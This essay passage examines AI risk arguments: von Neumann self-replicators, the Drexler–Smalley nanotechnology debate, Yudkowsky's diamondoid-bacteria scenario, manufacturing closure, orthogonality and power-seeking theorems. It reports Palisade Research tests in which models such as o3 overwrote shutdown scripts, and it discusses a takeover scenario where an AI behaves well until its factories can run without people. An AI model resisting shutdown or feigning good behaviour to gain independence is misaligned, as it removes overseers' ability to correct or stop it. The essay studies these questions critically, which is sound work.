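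The delay may not matter if people only want to understand the result. The researcher David Manheim observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* (2025) that people can mostly follow superhuman chess, because the game limits how strange a good move can be. He leaves open whether other subjects are like this. If an AI were looking for a flaw in a bank's software, an engineer might understand the flaw in minutes once someone pointed it out, but would need to find it before the AI used it.

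The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that AI can do frontier science, but he accepts that practical limits matter. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he writes that in closed domains such as games and mathematics, computers can make discoveries that humans can't, because people lack the endurance, speed or calculating power.

People can also use a result without understanding it, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did when they left the xv6 proof to a proof checker. In *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026), Angjelin Hila calls AI proofs in Lean the sharpest case of knowledge that is reliably true but that we no longer need to understand. Relying on a proof checker is a good way for people to keep some control over faster machines, but it doesn't make them equal to those machines as explainers, as Deutsch claimed they are.

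### From computable to imminent

The same gap weakens the opposite argument, that superintelligence is near because intelligence is computation and computers can run any computation. The universality theorem applies to a program for human thinking at any speed, whether it takes a thousand years to do an hour of thinking or does a thousand years of thinking in an hour. It also doesn't show how long it will take anyone to write such a program.

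Deutsch thinks AGI is possible, but he doesn't conclude from this that it is near. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argued that AGI must be possible because computation is universal, but also that the field had made no progress in six decades. According to Siskin's summary of a later talk, *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch said that AGI is inevitable but very hard, that there is no sign of it being imminent, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The last point doesn't follow from universality, but depends on Deutsch's theory of how people create knowledge.

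AGI could still arrive soon even if Deutsch is right that it needs a new idea. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this argument by listing landmarks in the development of modern language models. Modern deep learning (2010) came 43 years after multi-layer networks (1967), but the transformer took only seven more years, chatbots another five and chain of thought another two. The choice of landmarks is debatable, and a few dates can't establish a trend, but they do show that a new paradigm need not take decades.

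Deutsch has since named some evidence that would convince him. On 24 September 2025, he discussed quantum gravity with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a meeting described in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. AI systems have since solved famous mathematics problems, but people chose those problems, so Deutsch could consistently say that his test is still unmet.

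### What a brain proves

A simpler argument that machines can think starts from the brain. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) notes that Deutsch could have skipped the universality of computation and merely pointed out that the brain thinks. The brain is an existence proof, an actual example showing that something is possible.

This proof is also more informative than Turing's theorem, because a brain has a known size and power consumption. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts, and learns a language from perhaps 100 million words, whereas language models train on trillions. Human-level intelligence therefore doesn't need a planet-sized computer or more text than anyone could read. Any argument that the necessary computation is physically out of reach would also rule out human brains, unless it identifies something brains do that computers can't.

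The brain is less informative about how hard it would be to build a machine that thinks. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. A single high-end AI chip can now do about that many. But the brain's software came from hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how much of that process engineers can skip. The Sun is a similarly limited existence proof for fusion power. Physicists have known since the 1930s that it runs on nuclear fusion, but its gravity holds its fuel together because it has the mass of 330,000 Earths, and engineers who want a fusion power station have had to look for another way to confine the fuel.

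We also can't tell from the brain how far machines can exceed human ability. A human head has to fit through a birth canal, and nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most, more than two million times slower than light. These limits are reasons to expect machines that think faster and remember more, which Deutsch accepts. But we can't learn from any existing brain whether a mind with a thousand times the hardware would have much better ideas or only the same ideas sooner.

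A machine might not need better ideas than people have to be dangerous. A mind as able as John von Neumann's is physically possible, since his existed, and if someone could run such a mind as software, they could also copy it. In the comments under Häggström's post, someone quotes a supporter of Deutsch who offers the reassurance that an AGI with a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be roughly as good as 1,000 people. But 1,000 people of von Neumann's ability, working day and night towards one goal, could do a great deal of harm even if none of them were superhuman.

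## Universal constructors and molecular assemblers

A universal computer can run any program, but it produces only patterns of symbols. To operate without people, an AI would also need machines that build things, including copies of themselves. John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s.

### How a machine can copy itself

Living things produce offspring like themselves, and over many generations some lineages have become far more complicated. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann explained why each generation of machines seems bound to be simpler than the last. A machine that builds another must contain a complete description of it, plus rules for following the description.

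Self-copying also seems to lead to an infinite regress, because a machine's complete description of itself would have to include a description of that description, and so on.

Von Neumann's solution uses three machines and a tape. Let φ(X) be a tape that describes a machine X. Machine A can build any X from φ(X), using up the tape as it works. Machine B copies tapes. Machine C controls the other two:

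1. C makes B produce two new copies of φ(X).
2. C makes A build X from one of them.
3. C attaches the other copy to X and releases both.

Now let X be the combined machine A + B + C. Starting with the tape φ(A + B + C), it produces another A + B + C with its own copy of the tape, and the new machine can do the same. The tape describes only the three machines. B copies it without interpreting it, as a photocopier copies a page, so the tape never has to describe itself and there is no infinite regress. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-replicators, identifies this use of the tape as both instructions and data to copy as the fundamental part of the design.

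Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide. Von Neumann described this arrangement several years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

The tape can also describe a fourth machine, D, that does some other job. If a chance error changes that part of the tape, the descendants inherit the change, so they can become more complicated than their ancestors. The argument that machines can only build simpler machines is therefore wrong.

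### A world made of squares

In von Neumann's first version, the machine floats on a lake among an unlimited supply of loose parts, including girders, muscles, cutters and welders. Arthur Burks, who completed von Neumann's book after von Neumann died in 1957, explains in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (1969) that exact rules for how the parts move and touch would have been complicated and taught us little. At the suggestion of the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, von Neumann replaced the lake with a cellular automaton, an endless grid of squares that all follow one rule. At each step, a square's next state depends only on its present state and those of its four neighbours.

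Each square has 29 possible states. One is blank, and 20 belong to the working components, which are a junction, four arrows that carry pulses, and four special arrows whose pulses can erase ordinary arrows. The remaining eight are intermediate states that occur while incoming pulses turn a blank square into a component. To build something, the machine extends an arm over blank squares and sends pulses along it, and the sequence of pulses determines which component appears at the tip.

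In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny estimated that the machine and its tape would fill about 200,000 squares, far too many for the computers of the time. Programmers began to publish working versions forty years later, some of them with three extra states:

| Design | States | Squares in the machine | Squares in the tape | Steps to make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobili and Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
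| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Goucher and Buckley, 2012 | 32 | 3,957 | 8,920 | 180 million |

The 1995 machine would have needed two years to copy itself at 1,000 steps a second, and its designers published it without having seen it do so. A desktop computer using a faster algorithm can now run the whole copying process in minutes.

A pattern that only copies itself can be much simpler. In 1989 John Byl designed one with 12 squares, in a different cellular automaton, that copies itself in 25 steps. It can't build anything else. Von Neumann's machine can build any pattern of resting squares from a description, but it is universal only for this class of patterns. Some other patterns in the grid have no possible predecessor, so no machine could build them.

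The proof shows that self-reproduction is consistent with simple, fixed rules, but it assumes away most of what makes building difficult. A blank square turns into a component when the right pulses arrive, so the machine never has to gather raw material. Pulses use no energy, and the rules never fail. The absence of errors matters because most accidental changes to the machine destroy it. Von Neumann also chose the grid's rules to make construction possible, whereas a molecular assembler would have to work under the existing laws of chemistry.

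He acknowledged these gaps. By starting with ready-made parts, he said, one has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He planned to deal with fuel and energy later.

### What constructor theory means by "possible"

David Deutsch has proposed a theory of construction that applies to real physics, reviewed in *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026). A constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to do it again, as a catalyst approximately does. A task is possible if the laws of physics set no limit on how accurately a constructor could perform it, and impossible otherwise. A universal constructor would be a programmable machine that could perform every possible task.

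Marletto and colleagues object that von Neumann's grid cut his machine off from real physics. They also report Marletto's argument that, if the laws of nature don't already contain the designs of living things, accurate self-reproduction of anything complex requires a description that can be copied separately from the machinery that reads it. This would strengthen von Neumann's result by making his arrangement necessary as well as sufficient. They do not prove that anyone could build a universal constructor, but they expect such a proof to exist.

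Even with such a proof, we wouldn't know what a universal constructor would cost or when one might appear. A task is possible if, for every error ε above zero, some constructor could perform it with an error smaller than ε. Suppose the cheapest such constructor costs 1/ε² billion dollars. Reducing the error to one in a thousand would then cost a million billion dollars, several times what the world produces in a year, and the task would still count as possible. The definition deliberately leaves out money, time and whether anyone knows how to build the constructor, because the theory is meant to be "implementation-agnostic" (*String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, 2026).

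The theory also includes the principle that any combination of possible tasks is possible. This is reasonable if a better constructor is always available for each step, but in a laboratory someone has to invent it. A device that places each part correctly 99.9% of the time and cannot correct mistakes would assemble a million parts without an error less than once in 10⁴³⁴ attempts.

In *A Kibitzer in the Game of Constructors*, Vedral imagines a personal constructor that makes a burger, a house or a car at the press of a button. A restaurant kitchen already approximates a constructor for burgers fairly well, and the theory doesn't imply that a personal one would be cheaper.

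### Drexler, Smalley and the ribosome

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler moved the discussion from grids to molecules. He proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build things by positioning reactive molecules precisely. He expected them to bring enormous benefits, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves, and thinking machines, would endanger humanity and other living things.

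Every living cell contains something similar. A ribosome reads instructions copied from DNA and joins amino acids in the specified order to make a protein. A bacterium has thousands of ribosomes and can build a complete copy of itself. Cells show that molecular machines can follow a description and reproduce.

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were physically impossible. To control a reaction, he said, an assembler would need many tiny fingers to hold all the atoms involved, but the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and the atoms would stick to them. Smalley and Drexler debated this in letters that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

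Drexler replied that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes, would have no such fingers. They would position whole molecules, whose atoms hold one another in place. This is a good answer because an argument that ruled out all precise molecular assembly would rule out ribosomes too.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but questioned what it could make. The enzymes we know work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in water. Living things produce a vast range of materials, but no steel, aluminium or silicon crystals. Drexler's machines would either work in water and have the same limits as life, or work without it and need a kind of chemistry that nobody had found.

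Drexler answered that his proposed "nanofactories" would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together in a dry environment, without enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers would change the conditions or make something else. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably this way would make "a very, very short list".

Smalley's narrower objection is much better than his original one. Ribosomes prove that molecular machines can make proteins in water, but not that anything can build diamond in a vacuum by pushing molecules together. Once Drexler's design no longer resembled a cell, he couldn't use the cell as an existence proof and had to rely on calculations. Smalley then overreached by treating Drexler's lack of a working strategy as implicit agreement that the idea couldn't work, even though many workable inventions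 began without one.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that a single working design would prove molecular assemblers feasible, while a proof of impossibility would have to exclude every design. They are right about the logic, but the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't mean an assembler will be built soon, as their own forecast illustrates. They counted 45 years between the first hand-operated self-copying blocks, in 1957, and the first fully automatic version, made of Lego, in 2002. Biologists had assembled a living amoeba from the parts of other amoebas in the early 1970s, so adding another 45 years suggested a first molecular assembler between 2015 and 2019, but none appeared.

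Expert reviews didn't settle the matter. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that the speeds, error rates and range of reactions such systems could eventually achieve "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". Britain's Royal Society said it had seen no evidence that such machines were possible.

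By then Drexler was making a more limited claim. In 1986 he had written that assemblers would let people "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing, his later name for the idea, "does not include the concept of a 'universal assembler'" that could make any possible object. A nanofactory would make a wide but limited range of products from a few common elements.

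The limited version would still be alarming if it worked as Drexler calculated. GiveWell lists his estimate that such factories could double in number in less than 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. Forty doublings would turn one kilogram of factory into a billion tonnes in under five days, if materials and energy never ran short. Drexler says this couldn't happen by accident, because someone would have to design machines that could replicate in the wild.

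### Diamondoid bacteria

Eliezer Yudkowsky brought molecular machines into the case for AI risk. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes a superintelligent AI that uses biological molecules to make simple machines, which then make better ones. The last stage is "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that replicate using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might find a better method.

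In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist investigated how close laboratories had come to building such machines. The physicist found that "diamondoid bacteria" was Yudkowsky's own term, but that researchers had worked on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the building of diamond-like structures by mechanically placing molecules. Freitas and Merkle helped lead a collaboration on it from the early 2000s, which planned to sell nanofactories by 2030.

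Almost all of the collaboration's publications were theoretical. One paper simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The simulated tools tended to stick to each other, and the best version failed in four of five attempts, though a later paper reported reliable success. The only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond surfaces are so hard to image that the team couldn't have told whether an attempt had worked. They moved to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch. The essay reports finding no evidence that anyone had placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond in this way.

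The author guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. The essay assesses only one proposed method and doesn't claim to prove nanofactories impossible or to refute AI risk in general.

The history of a small, poorly funded project is evidence of how hard the work is for humans, and a superintelligence might find it much easier. In 2023 the author could only guess how much AI would speed up research. AI systems have since become far better at theoretical work, so an estimate based on the pace of human theorists deserves less weight now. But the Nottingham team had to stop because of its instruments. An AI would also have to build equipment, prepare samples and find out why an experiment had failed, and that physical work takes time.

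The essay is a stronger objection to the claim that the scenario is a lower bound. A lower bound should be something we're sure we can achieve, and this one depended on calculations that the National Academy wouldn't rely on and that experimenters had barely begun to test. Diamond also isn't better than biological material in every way. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* notes that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of proteins.

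Yudkowsky's defenders also say that an AI could use some other method, so their argument doesn't depend on diamond. Ruling out one method should still lower our estimate of the danger a little. If an AI had ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 65%, and with nine it would be 61%. The drop should be larger if the best-studied method is the one ruled out, because there was less reason to believe in the others to begin with.

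*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* offers two such alternatives: an engineered organism that grows and also builds large machines, and a robotic factory that makes more robotic factories. The essay considers the second obviously possible and cites an estimate that such factories could double in number every five weeks. Forty doublings would then take almost four years instead of five days, which is slow enough for people to notice but still frighteningly fast.

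Yudkowsky now relies more on biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, points out that algae are already solar-powered, self-replicating factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide or less. Because algae exist, they are a much firmer lower bound than diamondoid bacteria. But the supplement uses them to support the idea of tiny factories that could build almost any machine on instruction, which algae don't do. The same problem came up in the comments under *If Drexler Is Wrong*, where one reader proposed remote-controlled biological robots that would multiply as fast as insects. Another replied that these robots would have to do much more than real insects do, because fruit flies can't learn most of what an AI would need them to do.

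No laboratory has announced a working molecular assembler since the 2023 investigation. One of its readers knew of at least two private companies pursuing the technology. The people GiveWell interviewed in 2015 thought a sudden dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Closure

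A replicator of any size needs a source of parts. Engineers call a system closed if it can make all of its own parts and obtain all of its own inputs without outside supply. Michael Arbib described the problem of closure in 1969, according to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter by Taylor and Dorin. The space engineer Alex Ellery, in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, calls closure the most critical issue for self-replication and argues that it has to be nearly 100% for matter, energy and information. Von Neumann's grid is closed automatically because every part is a state that a blank square can take.

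In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, Peter Marinko (2026) explains why closure is so hard in practice. He considers spacecraft that land on an asteroid, mine it and build copies of themselves. Physics doesn't forbid this, he writes, but most accounts cover the mining and building in a single sentence. A furnace needs a heat-resistant lining, and making that lining takes another furnace. Almost all electrical wire is insulated with plastic made from petrochemicals, which come from organisms that lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Marinko says he knows of no study that works out every step of even one simple process, such as turning asteroid rock into finished iron parts.

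A 1980 NASA study proposed something easier, a 100-ton "seed" factory that would grow and replicate on the Moon (Freitas, 1981). Marinko reports that the study assumed 90 to 96% closure, with Earth supplying the rest. At 96%, each new 100-ton factory needs four tons of imports. Growing from one factory to 1,024 would take only ten doublings but more than 4,000 tons of imports. If Earth could send only 40 tons a year, even this small gap in closure would make growth linear instead of exponential, because the Moon could gain only ten factories a year, however many it already had.

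The missing few percent are also the hardest parts to make. Marinko lists semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. In the comments on *If Drexler Is Wrong*, a reader estimated that an ordinary machine shop would need about five years to make a copy of itself, not counting things it can't realistically make, such as electronics, high-speed steel and perhaps bearings. The two lists overlap a good deal, although Marinko's concerns asteroids and the reader's concerns a workshop on Earth.

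Several of Marinko's readers answered that life has solved the problem. Algae do achieve closure, using little more than sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. But their parts are mostly proteins, fats and sugars, so an AI that runs on silicon chips would still need an answer to Smalley's question of how to get from those materials to chips.

Industrial economies do make chips, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* treats the manufacturing economy as an existence proof of closure. Some critics object that an economy includes people. Freitas and Merkle reject this objection, but it matters a great deal for AI risk, where the question is whether machines could operate without people. Even the Japanese factory they mention, where robots build 1,000 robots a year, starts with a supply of robot parts.

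For this reason, the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. Nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken chips. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need its own manufacturing before it could safely kill the people who keep its computers running, and his scenario includes tiny factories partly to meet this need.

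Closure is much less of an obstacle while people are still around. An AI on Earth has air, water, rich ores and a world economy, so it can buy whatever it can't make. It would need full closure only before turning against its suppliers, and until then it would have good reason to be helpful. One reader of *If Drexler Is Wrong* predicted that such an AI would seem perfectly well behaved until its factories could run without people. Mines, smelters and chip plants are hard to hide, but they would give little warning if companies were already automating them to save money.

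## Theorems about goals and power-seeking

An AI with its own factories would be dangerous only if it had a reason to turn against people. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued from general principles that an advanced AI could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to seek power.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the first of these claims the orthogonality thesis. It states that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent AI could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

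Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being, a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty it needs to grasp them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a very intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. His indifference to pain on Tuesdays may be irrational, but it needn't stop him from planning well.

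The orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, the weakest of the four standards of possibility. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence some particular goal would be easy in practice. It would still be true if every AI ever built turned out kind, and it gives no information about which goals training produces. Bostrom adds that an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This engineering claim was more plausible when people expected to write an AI's goals by hand. Language models learn from human writing, and nobody knows how to give one a single simple goal.

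### A robot with four options

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for almost any final goal, such as staying in operation, keeping the same goals, and acquiring technology and resources. For example, an AI that wants to count grains of sand has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't continue counting. Bostrom uses the thesis to try to predict what an AI will do without knowing its final goal.

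In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this for Markov decision processes, which are models of planning with states and rewards. Suppose a robot must choose one of four states and stay there forever. In one state it is off, and in the others it paints, gardens or plays chess. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so being off is best only a quarter of the time.

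The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward goes to a state other than being off. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. If the agent can either enter a state with no exit or settle permanently somewhere else, then at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour avoiding that state as favour entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

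They also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and E averages over reward functions. When the robot is off, its power is 1/2, the average of one random number. At a fork that leads to painting, gardening and chess, its power is 3/4, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

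### From random rewards to trained systems

Applying the theorem to real AI requires assuming that trained systems resemble optimal policies for randomly drawn rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that nobody yet understood formally when power-seeking policies disempower others.

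*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a later paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the result beyond optimal decision-making to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as changing a system's parameters can redirect it from one outcome to another. But Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on".

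Turner has since come to doubt that they do. In current methods, the reward controls how strongly each example changes the network, but this doesn't imply that the trained network has reward as its goal. Turner regrets spending thousands of hours on the theorems and has called both papers irrelevant counting arguments, though he thinks the theorems could still be informative about systems that plan with goals of their own.

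Counting arguments of this kind also fail the proves-too-much test. Researchers trained a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. Nearly all the functions that fit those 992 answers are wrong about most other sums, so someone who counted functions would expect the network to learn nothing general. But it learned to solve sums it had never seen. What a network learns depends on which functions training favours, and counting ignores this, as does the uniform average in the no-free-lunch theorems.

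Some people who worry about AI reply that the danger lies in plans rather than goals, because most plans for achieving something very difficult would harm people along the way. That may be true of plans picked at random. But an AI that is unwilling to lie will pick different plans from one that is willing to, so this argument also needs a premise about what training produces.

### Dreamland and the old lady

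In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that an argument for catastrophe must show that AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Thorstad says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to him.

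Thorstad's best objection is the Dreamland problem. Suppose we replace the robot's single "off" state with seven connected states in which it dreams harmlessly and which it can never leave. There are now ten places to settle, and the best is a dream 70% of the time. The reasoning that made shutdown unattractive now implies that most robots would choose to dream, which would make the safety problem absurdly easy to solve. A defender could reply that a sensible robot would value the seven dreams about equally because they are much alike. Thorstad agrees, but then counting the states on each side doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

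A better defence is that a running machine can bring about more varied results than one that is off, however we divide those results into states. This is true, but it matters only if the machine's goals depend on how the results differ.

Treating rewards as random also ignores the influence of the people who design the system. Someone could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Three quarters of the possible rankings of these options put a harmful one first, but that doesn't mean a decent person will probably harm her.

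An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares relies less on counting. It divides the universe into regions and shows that an agent with no interest in a region will take its resources whenever they are more useful elsewhere. If the agent cares about the region only up to some limit, it will still do this for a large enough gain. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since people who care nothing for coffee beans grind them up every morning, and replies that designers could give the region where humans live a large weight. This is harder than Thorstad suggests, because nobody sets such a weight directly in a language model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also shows that an AI that cares about people only a little might not care enough to leave them their resources.

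There is some evidence that training can instil the wrong goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to chop trees as fast as possible and caused deforestation in new surroundings. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems learn from more varied data, and observes that no known case comes close to the kind of error that would disempower humanity. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is weak evidence, because a model can answer a hypothetical question well and still behave badly when it has a task and tools.

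### Survival and Russian roulette

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that an AI's desires would be random but assumes it for the sake of argument. Given any two particular courses of action, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. When it has more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, or lead to more choices later.

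The bias towards keeping desires arises for the same reason as in the robot example. Suppose an agent can choose outcome a or b if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose a if it changes them. There are then three possible futures, and the agent keeps its desires in two of them. If the agent's liking for each future is an independent draw from the same distribution, it prefers to keep its desires two thirds of the time.

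But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Suppose an agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. If it can play up to nine rounds, it has ten possible plans, only one of which is to stay safe from the start. An agent with random desires will therefore usually prefer to play at least once, even though each round has a one-in-six chance of killing it. And an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to acquire a fortune, because doing so would delay the delivery.

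Gallow's result does not refute instrumental convergence. Even if either of any two complete plans is equally likely to be the better one, nearly all the plans worth following might begin with the same step, such as earning money. Whether they do depends on the environment, and Gallow's examples contain nothing that works like money or technology. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow defended a draft of the paper by asking anyone who objected to how he spread probability over desires to say which distribution to use instead. That is a fair request, and answering it requires studying how training shapes goals.

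Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't being irrational, since it no longer has the goal it is failing to serve. But a machine that ranks its options by how much sand it expects to count would still rank changing its goal near the bottom, whether or not doing so would be irrational.

### Does coherence produce goal-directed machines?

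These arguments all assume that an advanced AI would pursue some goal consistently. The usual support is a coherence argument. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap, and could keep swapping until their money ran out. A capable system therefore has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and an agent with fully consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising a single score, called a utility function.

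Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that this shows only some pressure towards consistency. How strong that pressure is, and how strong it would have to be to lead to disaster, are empirical questions. A system might also try to make its preferences consistent and fail. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still form a cycle.

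Perfect utility maximisation would take too much computation for any real machine, so Grace expects something looser. A house-tidying robot could run on a huge number of rules like "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to keep houses tidy, and none of its rules would lead it to make itself more consistent. Even a consistent system need not seek power. A robot that only twitches is consistent if it values only twitching, and a chess program that cares only about the current timed game has no reason to spend time gathering resources.

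Grace also suggested that customers might mostly want systems that transform inputs in known ways rather than act like agents. That guess looks weaker now that companies sell agents that work on long tasks by themselves. Her broader point has held up better. An agent can pursue an assigned task for hours without trying to control everything that might affect it, much as an employee can work hard for Walmart without wanting Walmart to rule the world.

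### Models that blocked their own shutdown

Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have a reason to keep itself running. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether language models would resist being shut down. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer it could control. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut the computer down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, for example by overwriting the script. When it was instructed to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. Palisade later tested more models and found sabotage rates as high as 97% under some conditions.

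Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the resistance came from unclear instructions, since the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent this. When the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade then tried its own clearer instructions. Most models resisted less, but o3 and xAI's Grok 4 still sometimes sabotaged the script.

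So a trained model can block its own shutdown without anyone asking it to. This doesn't confirm the theorem about random rewards, because an assigned task is not a randomly drawn goal. Palisade suggested that the behaviour may come from training on maths and coding that rewards models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions. If that is right, developers could reduce the behaviour by changing what they reward, and they would have learned this from experiments rather than a proof.

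The rates also can't be used to estimate how often deployed systems resist shutdown. Palisade designed the conflict between the task and the shutdown, and put the shutdown script where the model could edit it. A company that runs a model can normally stop it from hardware the model doesn't control. The tests didn't measure whether a model would copy itself or gather resources to keep running. Changing a few words in the instructions changed the results so much that no single rate would describe even the models Palisade tested.

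## How philosophers of risk treat mere possibilities

Palisade tested whether existing models resist shutdown, but many warnings about AI concern future systems that nobody can test yet. These warnings therefore rest on the claim that something could happen. Philosophers were already arguing in the 2000s about what such claims justify, mostly in debates about nanotechnology and climate change.

### When "if" turns into "then"

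In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) objects to a common way of writing about future technology. A writer starts with "if this ever becomes possible", moves on to a consequence that demands attention now, and has dropped the "if" by the end of the sentence. For example, it is true that if we could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Without the "if", this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts that research can soon deliver immortality is complicit in murder.

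Extrapolating a trend can also hide the "if". A workshop on brain–computer interfaces noted that patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and suggested that the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from selecting letters by concentration to anything like speech. He was right to distrust the forecast, which failed, but he was too sure that the trend led nowhere. By 2023, implants could turn paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 60 to 80 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

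He objects on practical grounds that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who devote it to remote futures neglect technologies already changing their lives. He contrasts this with global warming, where the public first looked for evidence that the trend was real and then discussed what to do.

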